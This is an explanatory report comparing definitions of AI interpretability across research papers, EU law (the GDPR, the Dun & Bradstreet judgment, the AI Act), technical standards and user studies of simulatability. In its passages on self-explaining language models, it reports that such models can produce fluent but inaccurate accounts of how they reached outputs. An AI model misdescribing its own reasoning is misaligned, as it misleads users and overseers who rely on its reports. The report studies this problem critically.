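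The best reply to Krishnan is probably the argument from incompleteness. A test for discrimination detects only the kinds that somebody thought to test for. Measuring accuracy on past records, for instance, would not have revealed the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, which physicians spotted once they could read the feature. This argument supports using interpretability to find unexpected faults, but it doesn't show that all uses of the word "interpretability" have something in common.

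### The definitions side by side

*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, by Pan and Zhang, gives the most exact of the alternative definitions. It requires the outputs of systems A and B to agree within a chosen margin, and it measures how interpretable B is by A as the share of inputs on which they agree. If A is a loan officer who thinks only about income and B is the bank's system, that share equals the income rule's fidelity. A stricter version also requires A to have a counterpart for every intermediate result that people can observe in B, such as the number of good marks.

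Oddly, if A is a doctor's own judgement, this precise definition implies that a doctor who knows exactly why the pneumonia model underrates the danger of asthma does not "understand" the model on patients with asthma, because the doctor will disagree with its output. Pan and Zhang also concede that nobody can write down the human side of the comparison, because people may recognise a handwritten 4 in countless ways. In practice, they show users what each unit of a network responds to and ask whether it is meaningful.

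The table compares the definitions as their authors word them.

| Source | What is interpretable | To whom | Must the account be true? | Does it come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | a machine learning system | a human | not stated | not stated, though tests can give scores |
| Lipton | a model or its predictions, depending on the meaning | a human | yes for transparency, not necessarily for post-hoc explanations | yes |
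| Miller | a model, through its decisions | an observer | implied, since the observer must understand the cause | yes |
| Rudin | a model | users in a particular domain | the model is its own account | yes |
| Murdoch and colleagues | knowledge that people extract with a model | a particular audience | yes, as descriptive accuracy | yes |
| Montavon and colleagues | an abstract concept, such as a predicted class | a human | not stated | no |
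| Erasmus and colleagues | an explanation | whoever finds the explanation hard | not stated | yes |
| Chalmers | what an AI system is doing | theorists | implied by "explain" | not stated |
| Pan and Zhang | one system | another named system | outputs or steps must match within a margin | yes |
| Graziani and colleagues | a system's working principles and outcomes | humans in general | yes, if "validity" means truth to the system | only in the relaxed version |

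The translation definition's main addition to earlier short definitions is an explicit condition on truth. Murdoch and colleagues had already asked for descriptive accuracy, but they treat it as something to maximise and sometimes to trade away, whereas the strict 2022 wording allows no loss.

Graziani and colleagues list measures of interpretability that other researchers use, including fidelity and the number of elements a person must read, but their definition doesn't include any. They also say that explanations can be adapted to the receiver, but they don't require anyone who calls a system interpretable to specify who that receiver is.

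### Four test cases

A **three-level decision tree** asks at most three yes-or-no questions before it gives an answer, and the bank's rule can take this form. Under nearly all the definitions, it is interpretable if people understand the questions. A tree that asks about "component 14" of some processed signal would not be decomposable in Lipton's sense, and Graziani and colleagues warn that even a simple model's features can be hard for non-experts to understand. Murdoch and colleagues would also require the tree to predict well, because people can understand an inaccurate tree and still learn nothing reliable about borrowers from it. Under the translation definition, the tree's accuracy doesn't affect how interpretable it is.

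A decision tree with 10,000 nodes has about 5,000 questions and 5,000 endpoints if every question has two answers. If the tree is evenly balanced, each decision takes only 12 or 13 questions. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. This tree is simulatable only in the second sense. It is also still decomposable, because each question can still have a plain meaning.

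The tree does fairly well under Miller's definition, since an observer can trace the path to any single decision. On Rudin's account, it has lost the sparsity that makes small trees useful, so it would sit low on the spectrum, if anywhere. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) argues that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehensibility, which also depends on the audience and the use. A customer who wants to know why they were refused needs only one path, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs all of them.

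The wording of the translation definition doesn't settle whether a decision tree with 5,000 paths is interpretable. Somebody could write out each path as a sentence in plain English and lose nothing, but no person could understand the whole document. Graziani and colleagues count trees as inherently interpretable because of their low complexity, which suggests that they would exclude one this large.

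Rudin does not consider a neural network interpretable just because a second model, called a surrogate, has been fitted to imitate its predictions. The network is still a black box, and the surrogate may use different features. Suppose a network uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and those features are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate that uses race could imitate the predictions quite well, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the network uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

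Such a surrogate fails Miller's test too, because changing only a person's race would not change the network's prediction. It could pass Doshi-Velez and Kim's test of predicting outputs, because people who used the race rule would often predict correctly. For Murdoch and colleagues, whether the surrogate qualifies depends on how well it describes what the network has learned. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a sensible middle position by treating an approximate model as a tool from which people can derive explanations, rather than as an explanation itself. On that view, the analyst still has to establish which of the surrogate's features matter in the original network.

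Graziani and colleagues list global surrogates among the techniques that provide interpretability. But under the strict wording of their definition, a surrogate qualifies only if it reproduces every outcome and reflects the system's working principles. The race rule would therefore fail even if it matched every prediction, though it might pass under the relaxed version.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition easily fits a language model that explains itself in fluent text, since the model presents its decisions in understandable terms. The definition doesn't require those explanations to be true, which matters most in this case. One experiment they propose, in which people pick the better of two explanations, could even reward fluency. Asking people to predict the model's next output would be a better check, because a false explanation should often lead them to predict wrongly.

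Lipton described the danger of plausible but inaccurate explanations before today's language models existed. Researchers had trained one model to play a game and another to put the first model's strategy into words, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to produce the sort of explanation people give, which need not describe how the first model chose its moves. Miller draws a related distinction between an explanation and a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Readers may not notice the difference. Silva and colleagues cite research in which people favoured simple explanations over more likely ones.

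The translation definition has a clear advantage here because its validity requirement rules out fluent text that misdescribes the model's working principles. But the accompanying classification counts self-explaining systems as interpretable by design, with no stated check on whether their explanations are true. A language model trained to explain itself could therefore be classified as interpretable and still fail the definition.

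### Reception since 2022

The translation definition seems to have had little influence on later definitions. Rahman and colleagues took theirs from elsewhere, and so did others. Chalmers refers readers to Doshi-Velez and Kim for a similar definition, and Mittelstadt also follows them. The criteria of Murdoch and colleagues are also used outside computer science. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* applies them to the search for groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment. It describes relevancy mainly as presenting results in a form decision-makers can reasonably understand, a weaker requirement than giving them insight into their problem.

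In August 2026, Innani and colleagues found that researchers still used "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably, and wrote a new vocabulary of seven terms for pathology. Following Lipton and later surveys, they distinguish interpretability from explainability. They call a model interpretable if a pathologist can understand its reasoning from its structure or ordinary outputs, without an added explanation. They evaluate added explanations separately and don't assume that these reveal the model's true reasoning.

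Their definition is narrower than the translation definition because post-hoc explanations can't make a model interpretable. It is also broader, since it counts a deep network that outlines cell nuclei on a slide as interpretable at the level of its output if a pathologist can check the outlines by eye. The translation definition would also require an account of how the network found them.

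## How do law, technical standards and the social sciences define interpretability?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. If an organisation makes an important decision about someone by purely automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. Judges have therefore had to work out what counts as an explanation. Graziani and colleagues define "AI interpretability" in EU law in almost the same words as the article, and list this definition beside their own global one.

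### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR creates a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it creates only a right to be informed. The wording of the binding articles supports the second reading. Article 22(3) lists the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Only recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision".

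Wachter and colleagues distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, which is roughly the difference between a global and a local explanation. Applicants who know the bank's two-mark rule and their own marks can work out why the bank refused them, so the distinction matters mainly for systems too complicated for people to work out the reasons for a decision this way.

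Other scholars cared less about what the right was called. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles pointed out that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that explanations should help people act, and that many people want the decision not to have happened, rather than an explanation of it. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars doubted that the right would be effective, partly because the rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. By the time the EU was finishing its AI Act, the research programme AlgoSoc thought the balance had shifted towards a right to explanation. An adviser to the EU's highest court had already read Article 15 of the GDPR as covering the reasons for a particular result.

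### Is a formula an explanation?

The Court of Justice of the EU largely ended the dispute with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but Dun & Bradstreet added nothing and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

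Saying that the bank's loan system weights its three marks equally explains very little, because the same would be true of a system that approved anyone with one good mark, or one that required all three. An applicant whose only good mark is income would get a loan from the first of these two but not the second.

The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to disclose much more: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

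The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Sending only a complex formula does not meet that requirement, and neither does describing every step in detail. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

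The judges began with the word "meaningful", which has different senses in the official translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance, while the English and German can suggest both intelligibility and value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the right, and reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

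The holding is very close to the translation definition. "Procedure and principles" corresponds to working principles, and "actually applied" requires the explanation to be true to the system. Even a formula that is completely true to the system can fail if the reader can't follow it.

But the Court of Justice requires less than a translation of the whole system. It suggests that the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. The bank could tell an applicant with only a high income, "You would have got the loan with low debt or a clean history." That is true, and it helps the applicant decide what to do next. But it would also be true of a system that required a high income plus one other good mark. That system would refuse an applicant with low debt and a clean history but no high income, whom the bank approves.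 So a person may be able to contest a decision without knowing the rule behind it. Graziani and colleagues' table lists this kind of counterfactual explanation as not providing interpretability, so an explanation could satisfy the law and still leave the system uninterpretable by their classification.

Some systems may be too complex to explain even in this way. Graziani and colleagues cite Ronan Hamon and co-authors, who worked through a COVID-19 scenario in 2021 and concluded that complex deep learning models are hard to reconcile with the requirement that non-experts can read the explanations. The judgment makes no exception for such models. A company that cannot explain its model would presumably have to use a simpler one or stop letting the model decide alone.

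Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further details. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access. This review also helps with a problem that the translation definition leaves open, because an authority that sees the underlying calculation can check whether a plausible explanation is true, which CK could not do from the explanation alone.

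### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds two provisions for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring. One of them, Article 13, requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them ("deployers") can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A loan officer who knows what a score predicts and how often it is wrong might be able to interpret and use it without knowing how the system calculates it. The article therefore concerns outcomes more than working principles. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that explanations come with a card describing, among other things, their limitations, and suggests that such cards could help developers comply.

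Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people affected by a decision may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision on the basis of the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act, and it wants EU guidelines to make explanations meaningful and useful for seeking redress. If BEUC is right about the definition, a formula alone would not satisfy Article 86 either.

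In July 2026 the EU postponed Article 13 through an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, give these dates:

| Provision | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
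| Article 13, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August, but it's unclear whether anyone can use it yet. It covers only systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, and the EU has postponed the classification rules. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, these provisions leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

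### Technical standards

Law leaves "interpretability" largely undefined, but standards bodies define it and related terms. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes".

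In NIST's terms, "the system counts good marks and approves at two" explains the loan system, while interpreting a refusal means understanding that the bank expects this applicant to default, not that it has found the applicant dishonest. A person could know how the system works without knowing what a refusal means, or the reverse. Both count as "interpretable" under the translation definition, since it covers working principles as well as outcomes, but it doesn't mention the purpose that gives an output its meaning.

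Neither NIST definition requires truth. NIST's earlier *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) does, under the principle of "explanation accuracy", which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. A separate principle requires explanations to be meaningful to their audience. An explanation can therefore meet one principle and fail the other, as when a formula is accurate but meaningless to a customer, or a letter is easy to understand but inaccurate.

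ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the AI vocabulary of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as a system's ability to express "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that this should answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system did the best thing. The word "important" permits omissions, and a list of factors need not show how the system combines them. A statement such as "We looked at your income, debt and payment history" might well satisfy the definition.

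Graziani and colleagues use a scale from Adrien Bibal and co-authors, who argue that a legal duty to explain in private decision-making may require the main features behind a decision, all the features, the way the features combine, or an understandable representation of the whole model. The ISO/IEC wording requires only the main features. The GDPR judgment requires the data and the procedure, but not the whole model. The strict translation definition requires all four levels of the scale.

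ISO and IEC have not used the words consistently either. Their 2020 technical report on testing AI systems defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works, and explainability as that of how a system reached a given result. NIST's framework instead puts mechanisms under "explainability". A later ISO/IEC specification, TS 6254 (2025), covers both terms and organises its guidance around what different stakeholders want from an explanation.

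Work on the AI Act has tended to follow NIST's usage. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 publications and treats explainability and interpretability as two dimensions of transparency. It calls a system interpretable if a person can correctly understand it and assign meaning to its outputs. Explainability can provide information about why the system produced an output even when people can't understand how. A bank that buys an "interpretable" credit model should probably ask which definition the supplier is using.

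### What the social sciences want from interpretability

The 2022 definition was meant to serve the social sciences too, but the paper's sections on them set out rather different requirements. The section on cognitive psychology is the easiest to reconcile with the definition. On this account, people understand new information by drawing on meanings they have built up from their own experience, so understanding varies from person to person. When people explain something, they also tend to pick a few causes that account for the aspects they care about, even if they have the complete set. Graziani and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation from transparency, which they describe as unbiased information about a system's internal mechanics.

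In the entry for sociology, interpretability "must define a social relationship of trust between the human and the machine". But a false explanation can also create trust. The bank could tell applicants with high incomes that its decisions depend only on income, and they might trust the system more. The paper mentions that people accept explanations in a highly biased way. Its medical case study gives a better aim. Users should know when a model makes errors, since maximum trust doesn't necessarily produce the best decisions. Learning this takes time, and the paper criticizes developers for replacing models too quickly for users to learn their weaknesses. It compares this to driving a car that keeps changing shape.

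Transparency matters in labour relations because it lets employees take part in decisions. If an employer uses AI to grade skills or organise work, employees need enough transparency to exercise their consultation rights, intervene, and find out whether the system discriminates. An explanation of one person's result is not enough. If a system assigns night shifts, for example, one worker may want to know what would have led to a day shift, but employee representatives negotiating over the system need to know the general rule and its effects on everyone. They need considerably more information about how the system works than the GDPR gives an individual.

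The ethics section is mainly about reasons. We expect a banker to explain a refusal and a doctor to explain why treatment is ending, and the section extends this expectation to AI. It first says that when an AI decision may affect a person, somebody needs to provide the causal chain that led to any damage. It then cites scholars who argue that people often don't need complete causal chains. A patient may be better served by a trustworthy account of understandable reasons in plain language.

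The cause of a decision may not justify it. "The system refused you because you had only one good mark" gives the cause of the refusal, but doesn't show that requiring two is fair. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that justification matters more in law than explanation. The translation definition can't provide justification on its own, because a translation of an unjustifiable system should show reasons that don't justify its decisions. But it can give people something specific to object to.

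### Does interpretation always lose something?

The definition says that translation must not affect validity, yet the same paper's ethics section concludes that interpretation "inevitably sacrifices meaning". Graziani and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens. An account can be so simple that it omits important details, or so technical that most users can't grasp it. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" is a good example of the first, and a bare formula would be one of the second. The section goes on to recommend "hospitality", meaning common ground between strangers such as a doctor and a patient, and mentions "fidelity" as a professional virtue. (This is not the fidelity that measures how often an account predicts a system's outputs.)

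This vocabulary resembles that of the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, whose book *On Translation*, published in French in 2004, discusses the translator's faithfulness and "linguistic hospitality", the pleasure of living in another's language and of receiving foreign words into one's own. The 2022 paper doesn't cite Ricoeur, and for the two kinds of omission it cites Helen Nissenbaum's work on online privacy. But one of its sixteen authors, Wessel Reijers, had co-written a 2020 book on technology ethics that draws heavily on Ricoeur, so it seems likely that the vocabulary came from Ricoeur.

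Ricoeur argues that a good translation can achieve only equivalence without identity. To prove that a French sentence and its English translation mean exactly the same, one would need a third text that stated their shared meaning independently of both languages. No such text exists, so a critic can only offer another translation. The translator has to serve both the author and the reader, and should give up the hope of a perfect version, much as a mourner accepts a loss. Ricoeur thinks translation is still worth doing, since hospitality becomes possible once the translator stops trying to abolish the difference between the languages.

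The argument applies only partly to AI. Anyone with access to the loan system can run all eight kinds of applicant through it and compare its decisions with an account of it, so no third text is needed. The two-mark rule matches its decision for all eight and also describes how the system decides, so "inevitably" is too strong for a system this small. Ricoeur's problem still applies to the words in the account. An applicant who missed one payment while in hospital may sincerely call their history clean although the bank records it as poor, and running the software again won't settle what "clean" ought to mean.

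The paper's two statements could both be true if the strict definition describes an ideal and the relaxed version describes what people can achieve. The paper does call its definition a shared goal, but the definition is worded as a test that systems pass or fail, and if loss is inevitable, every system fails.

A better reconciliation distinguishes omission from error. On this reading, a translation preserves validity if everything in it is true of the system, and the meaning it sacrifices is whatever it omits. "Applicants with high income and low debt get approved" omits a lot but misstates nothing. The income rule fails this test because it makes false predictions. This fits the most plausible reading of "validity" and Ricoeur's view that a translation can be faithful without being identical to the original.

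Requiring only that the account be true is too weak, because "the system uses information about applicants" would qualify. The account must also include enough for what the reader needs to do. The Court of Justice, for example, asked what CK needed in order to contest a decision. Adding this requirement makes the reconciliation work, but it changes the definition. In logic, where the validity condition comes from, every theorem has to survive translation, whatever the reader's purpose. Whether a system is interpretable would also depend on who is reading the account and why. If the bank published only what each refused applicant would have needed to get a loan, its system could be interpretable for those applicants but not for an auditor who has to check how it treats everyone else.

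## When is a translation understandable to a person, and how can that be tested?

Suppose the bank tells an applicant its two-mark rule. To find out whether the applicant has understood it, we could describe another customer and ask what the system will decide. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* turns this kind of test into a definition. Let m be the model, h the way a particular user reasons, and t a translation of the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user, under that translation, if

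h(t(x)) = t(m(x))

for every input x. This is the condition of inference equivariance, mentioned earlier. The left-hand side is the route through the user's reasoning and the right-hand side is the route through the model, and the two must always lead to the same answer.

### A model that reads digits

The paper's example uses pictures of zeros and ones, some of them red. For each picture, the model receives two numbers and outputs a third. Suppose a translator proposes that the first number means "one", the second means "red" and the output means "even", where 1 is yes and 0 is no.

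| Picture | Model's input | Model's output | Translated output | Translated input | User's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red zero | 0, 1 | 1 | even | not one, red | even |
| zero in another colour | 0, 0 | 1 | even | not one, not red | even |
| one in another colour | 1, 0 | 0 | not even | one, not red | not even |

The user knows that every picture shows a zero or a one, so a digit that isn't one must be zero, and zero is even. The model may instead have subtracted the first number from 1. Both methods give the same answer for each of the three pictures.

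The table leaves out a red one, though. A model could give all the outputs above and then output 1 for a red one. The translated output would be "even", but the user would say "not even", so the model would fail the definition.

### What follows from the definition

One consequence of the definition is that every function is interpretable in principle. A function only needs some translation and some user for whom the two routes agree, and the definition doesn't limit who that user is. For a large network, that user could be someone with the patience to do every multiplication by hand. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts this and treats interpretability as relative to a user, so a function can be interpretable without being easy for everyone to understand.

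A translation can also satisfy the equation while conveying nothing. For example, we could translate every input to the loan system as "an applicant" and every output as "a decision". A user who reasons that an applicant gets a decision would then never be wrong.

Interpretability also comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree on some inputs and not others. The loan officer who thinks only about income, for example, would agree with the bank's system 75% of the time.

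The main practical difficulty is the number of inputs to check. Three yes-or-no marks give eight combinations, and each further mark doubles the number. A picture of ten by ten black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The paper wrongly claims that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which physicists estimate at about 10⁸⁰. Even so, a computer checking a billion pictures a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

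Sampling avoids this problem if an estimate is enough. If a user correctly predicts the model's output for 300 randomly chosen inputs, we can be about 95% confident that the user would be wrong on at most 1% of such inputs. But a sample can't rule out rare exceptions, and the estimate may not hold for next year's applicants if they differ from this year's.

### Fewer variables and reliable words

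*Foundations of Interpretable Models* proposes to make a full check feasible by describing inputs with fewer variables, as long as these keep the information that matters for the output. In symbols, the requirement is

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X)

where X is the original input, C is the smaller set of variables and Y is the output. I(Y; X) is the *mutual information* between Y and X, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. To tell whether a pictured digit is even, it is enough to know whether it is a one. A table for "one" and "red" has only four rows, however many pixels the picture has, and we could drop "red" as well. The loan system has nothing to spare. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, leaving out the history mark loses half of the information about the decision, because history decides the outcome whenever income and debt disagree.

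This only works if the model and the user mean the same thing by each variable. The paper therefore defines a concept as a set of words together with exactly the objects they are true of. A translation is *sound* if each word and its translation are true of the same objects. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words are true of the same pictures. Translating it into "unum" ("one") is unsound because a picture of a red zero is red but doesn't show a one.

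The loan system shows why correct predictions can't replace this condition. Suppose a translator swaps two labels, calling the debt mark "history" and the history mark "debt". The system only counts good marks, so a user who knows the two-mark rule will still predict all eight decisions correctly. But a refused applicant with a low income, heavy debts and a clean history would read that their debt is fine and their history is poor. They might spend weeks looking for a missed payment that doesn't exist, when paying off debts would have got them the loan.

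The paper describes a similar case in which a model's labels for "zero" and "one" have swapped meanings and the two routes still agree. When the data allow several translations, developers need extra information to choose between them. They can fix the meanings during training or match the model's variables to human concepts afterwards.

The condition on words also brings back some of the original difficulty, because confirming that the model's "red" and the user's "red" cover the same pictures requires comparing them on as many pictures as before. Developers usually fit the model's concepts to reference labels for a sample of inputs, so the short table is a complete check only if the concepts also match on pictures outside the sample.

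### Four conditions

In a 2026 revision of this work, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, replace the single equation with four conditions. They hypothesise that a model is interpretable to a given user if it meets all of them:

- **Inference equivariance:** the user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- **Information invariance:** the model keeps only the input information that the task needs.
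- **Concept-closure invariance:** the model's variables mean what the user's words mean.
- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about. A user who can only think in weighted sums needs a model that is a weighted sum.

The revision concludes that a user's ability to predict outputs is "essential (but not enough)". For example, a user could predict all eight of the bank's decisions just by memorising them.

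To illustrate the fourth condition, the paper imagines a student and a researcher who both study a model with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂. The model's score is high when exactly one input is yes:

score = α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

The model's score is α + β when exactly one of the two inputs is yes, and β otherwise. The student can only think in weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To match the scores for two noes and for a single yes, the student has to set b to β and both weights to α. That gives 2α + β for two yeses, which is wrong unless α is zero. The researcher can also use a term that is 1 when both inputs are yes and 0 otherwise. Giving this term a weight of −2α corrects the score for two yeses, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

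The student already fails to predict the outputs, so this example doesn't show that prediction is insufficient. The memorised list shows it better, but it isn't clear that the fourth condition excludes the list. Perhaps a person who can keep eight rows in mind can reason with an eight-row table. Whether the condition excludes the list depends on which "mental models" we attribute to the user, and Barbiero and colleagues take these as given.

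The same assumption weakens their reply to Kevin Murphy, a machine-learning researcher who wrote in 2023 that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. They answer that three of their conditions refer to a user, so one definition can give different results for different people. That seems right, but the mathematics still doesn't cover the hardest part, which is describing the user.

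The four conditions are stricter than the translation definition in some respects. A decision tree that splits on single pixels fails the third condition, however small it is. Methods that score the importance of each input after training fail the second, because they still use all the original inputs. Graziani and colleagues, by contrast, accept black boxes with post-hoc explanations as interpretable. Tests of causal abstraction change a model's internal parts to see what happens, which none of the four conditions requires.

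### Do clear models help people?

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested the first condition on users. In a *simulatability* experiment, participants receive an account of a model and try to predict its outputs, and researchers estimate how often the predictions match. Some experiments also measure whether the account helps people make better decisions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum. Some participants saw a version with two features, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a base amount, and others saw a version with eight. Within each group, half saw the weights (a "clear" model) and half saw a black box. Everyone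 saw the same apartments, chosen so that the two versions gave the same rounded predictions, with one exception. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from the model's presentation.

In the first experiment, participants looked at an apartment and guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who were shown how a two-feature model worked guessed its predictions much more accurately than the other groups. Those who were shown how an eight-feature model worked did worst, even though they had all the information they needed to calculate the answer.

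The researchers also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box, but they found no significant difference. Following the model would have helped participants on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs, so its price was far too high. The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people with a black box. Later experiments looked for the reason.

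| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people correct the clear model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices at a tenth of New York levels | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated all the prices before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | some people got a warning about unusual apartments | yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

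Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the odd layout, which would explain why a warning removed the difference. In the first two experiments, having to predict the model's output may also have contributed to the difference. People with the clear two-feature model correctly predicted that it would give a very high price, and that number may have influenced their own estimate. People with a black box apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price, and this misunderstanding of the model led them to better estimates of their own.

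People's confidence in a model followed a different pattern from their understanding of it. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant, although people's advantage in predicting the two-feature model's output was as clear as before.

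These experiments show that people can understand how a model calculates and still miss an obvious mistake. This is consistent with the translation definition, which requires an understandable account but doesn't require that it improve decisions. Because the experiments used laypeople, one kind of task and one very simple kind of model, they can't show that transparency usually does harm.

### Which explanations help?

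A weighted sum can serve as its own explanation, but a neural network usually needs a separate one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The explanations were for one network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that used personal records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

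In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples of a network's decisions and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the *counterfactual* test, students saw an input and the network's output, and predicted what the network would do with an altered version of that input. They then repeated the test with an explanation of the original output.

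Two features of this design matter for testing a translation. The explanations never covered the test cases, so they couldn't give away the answers. The networks were right on half of the original inputs and wrong on the rest, so students couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer.

Most explanations made no clear difference to accuracy, but two did. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a model's behaviour around a single input, raised accuracy on the income records by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). Prototype explanations, which show a similar known case, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, from an average of about 63% (interval roughly 1 to 18 points). Combining explanations from four methods didn't clearly help.

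Even the two positive results are fairly weak evidence. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons using partly the same data, and we would expect about one to pass their threshold by chance even if no explanation helped anyone. Their sample was also small, so they could have missed real benefits.

One of their examples shows that a true explanation can be useless for predicting the next case. A network had rated a review as positive, and an explanation method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. In an altered version of the review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the condition no longer applied. Students had to predict the network's new rating, which was negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were right across all the explanation methods.

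Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted how accurately students could predict the network's outputs. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help students predict the outputs. This doesn't prove that ratings are worthless, but developers should not rely on asking people whether they understand an explanation to find out if it is understandable.

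### Explanations that language models write

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers. They used a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. A participant might see the question "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" with a model's answer, and then have to predict its answer for a sports car. Participants made their predictions first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. Participants also rated their confidence, so the researchers could measure it separately from accuracy.

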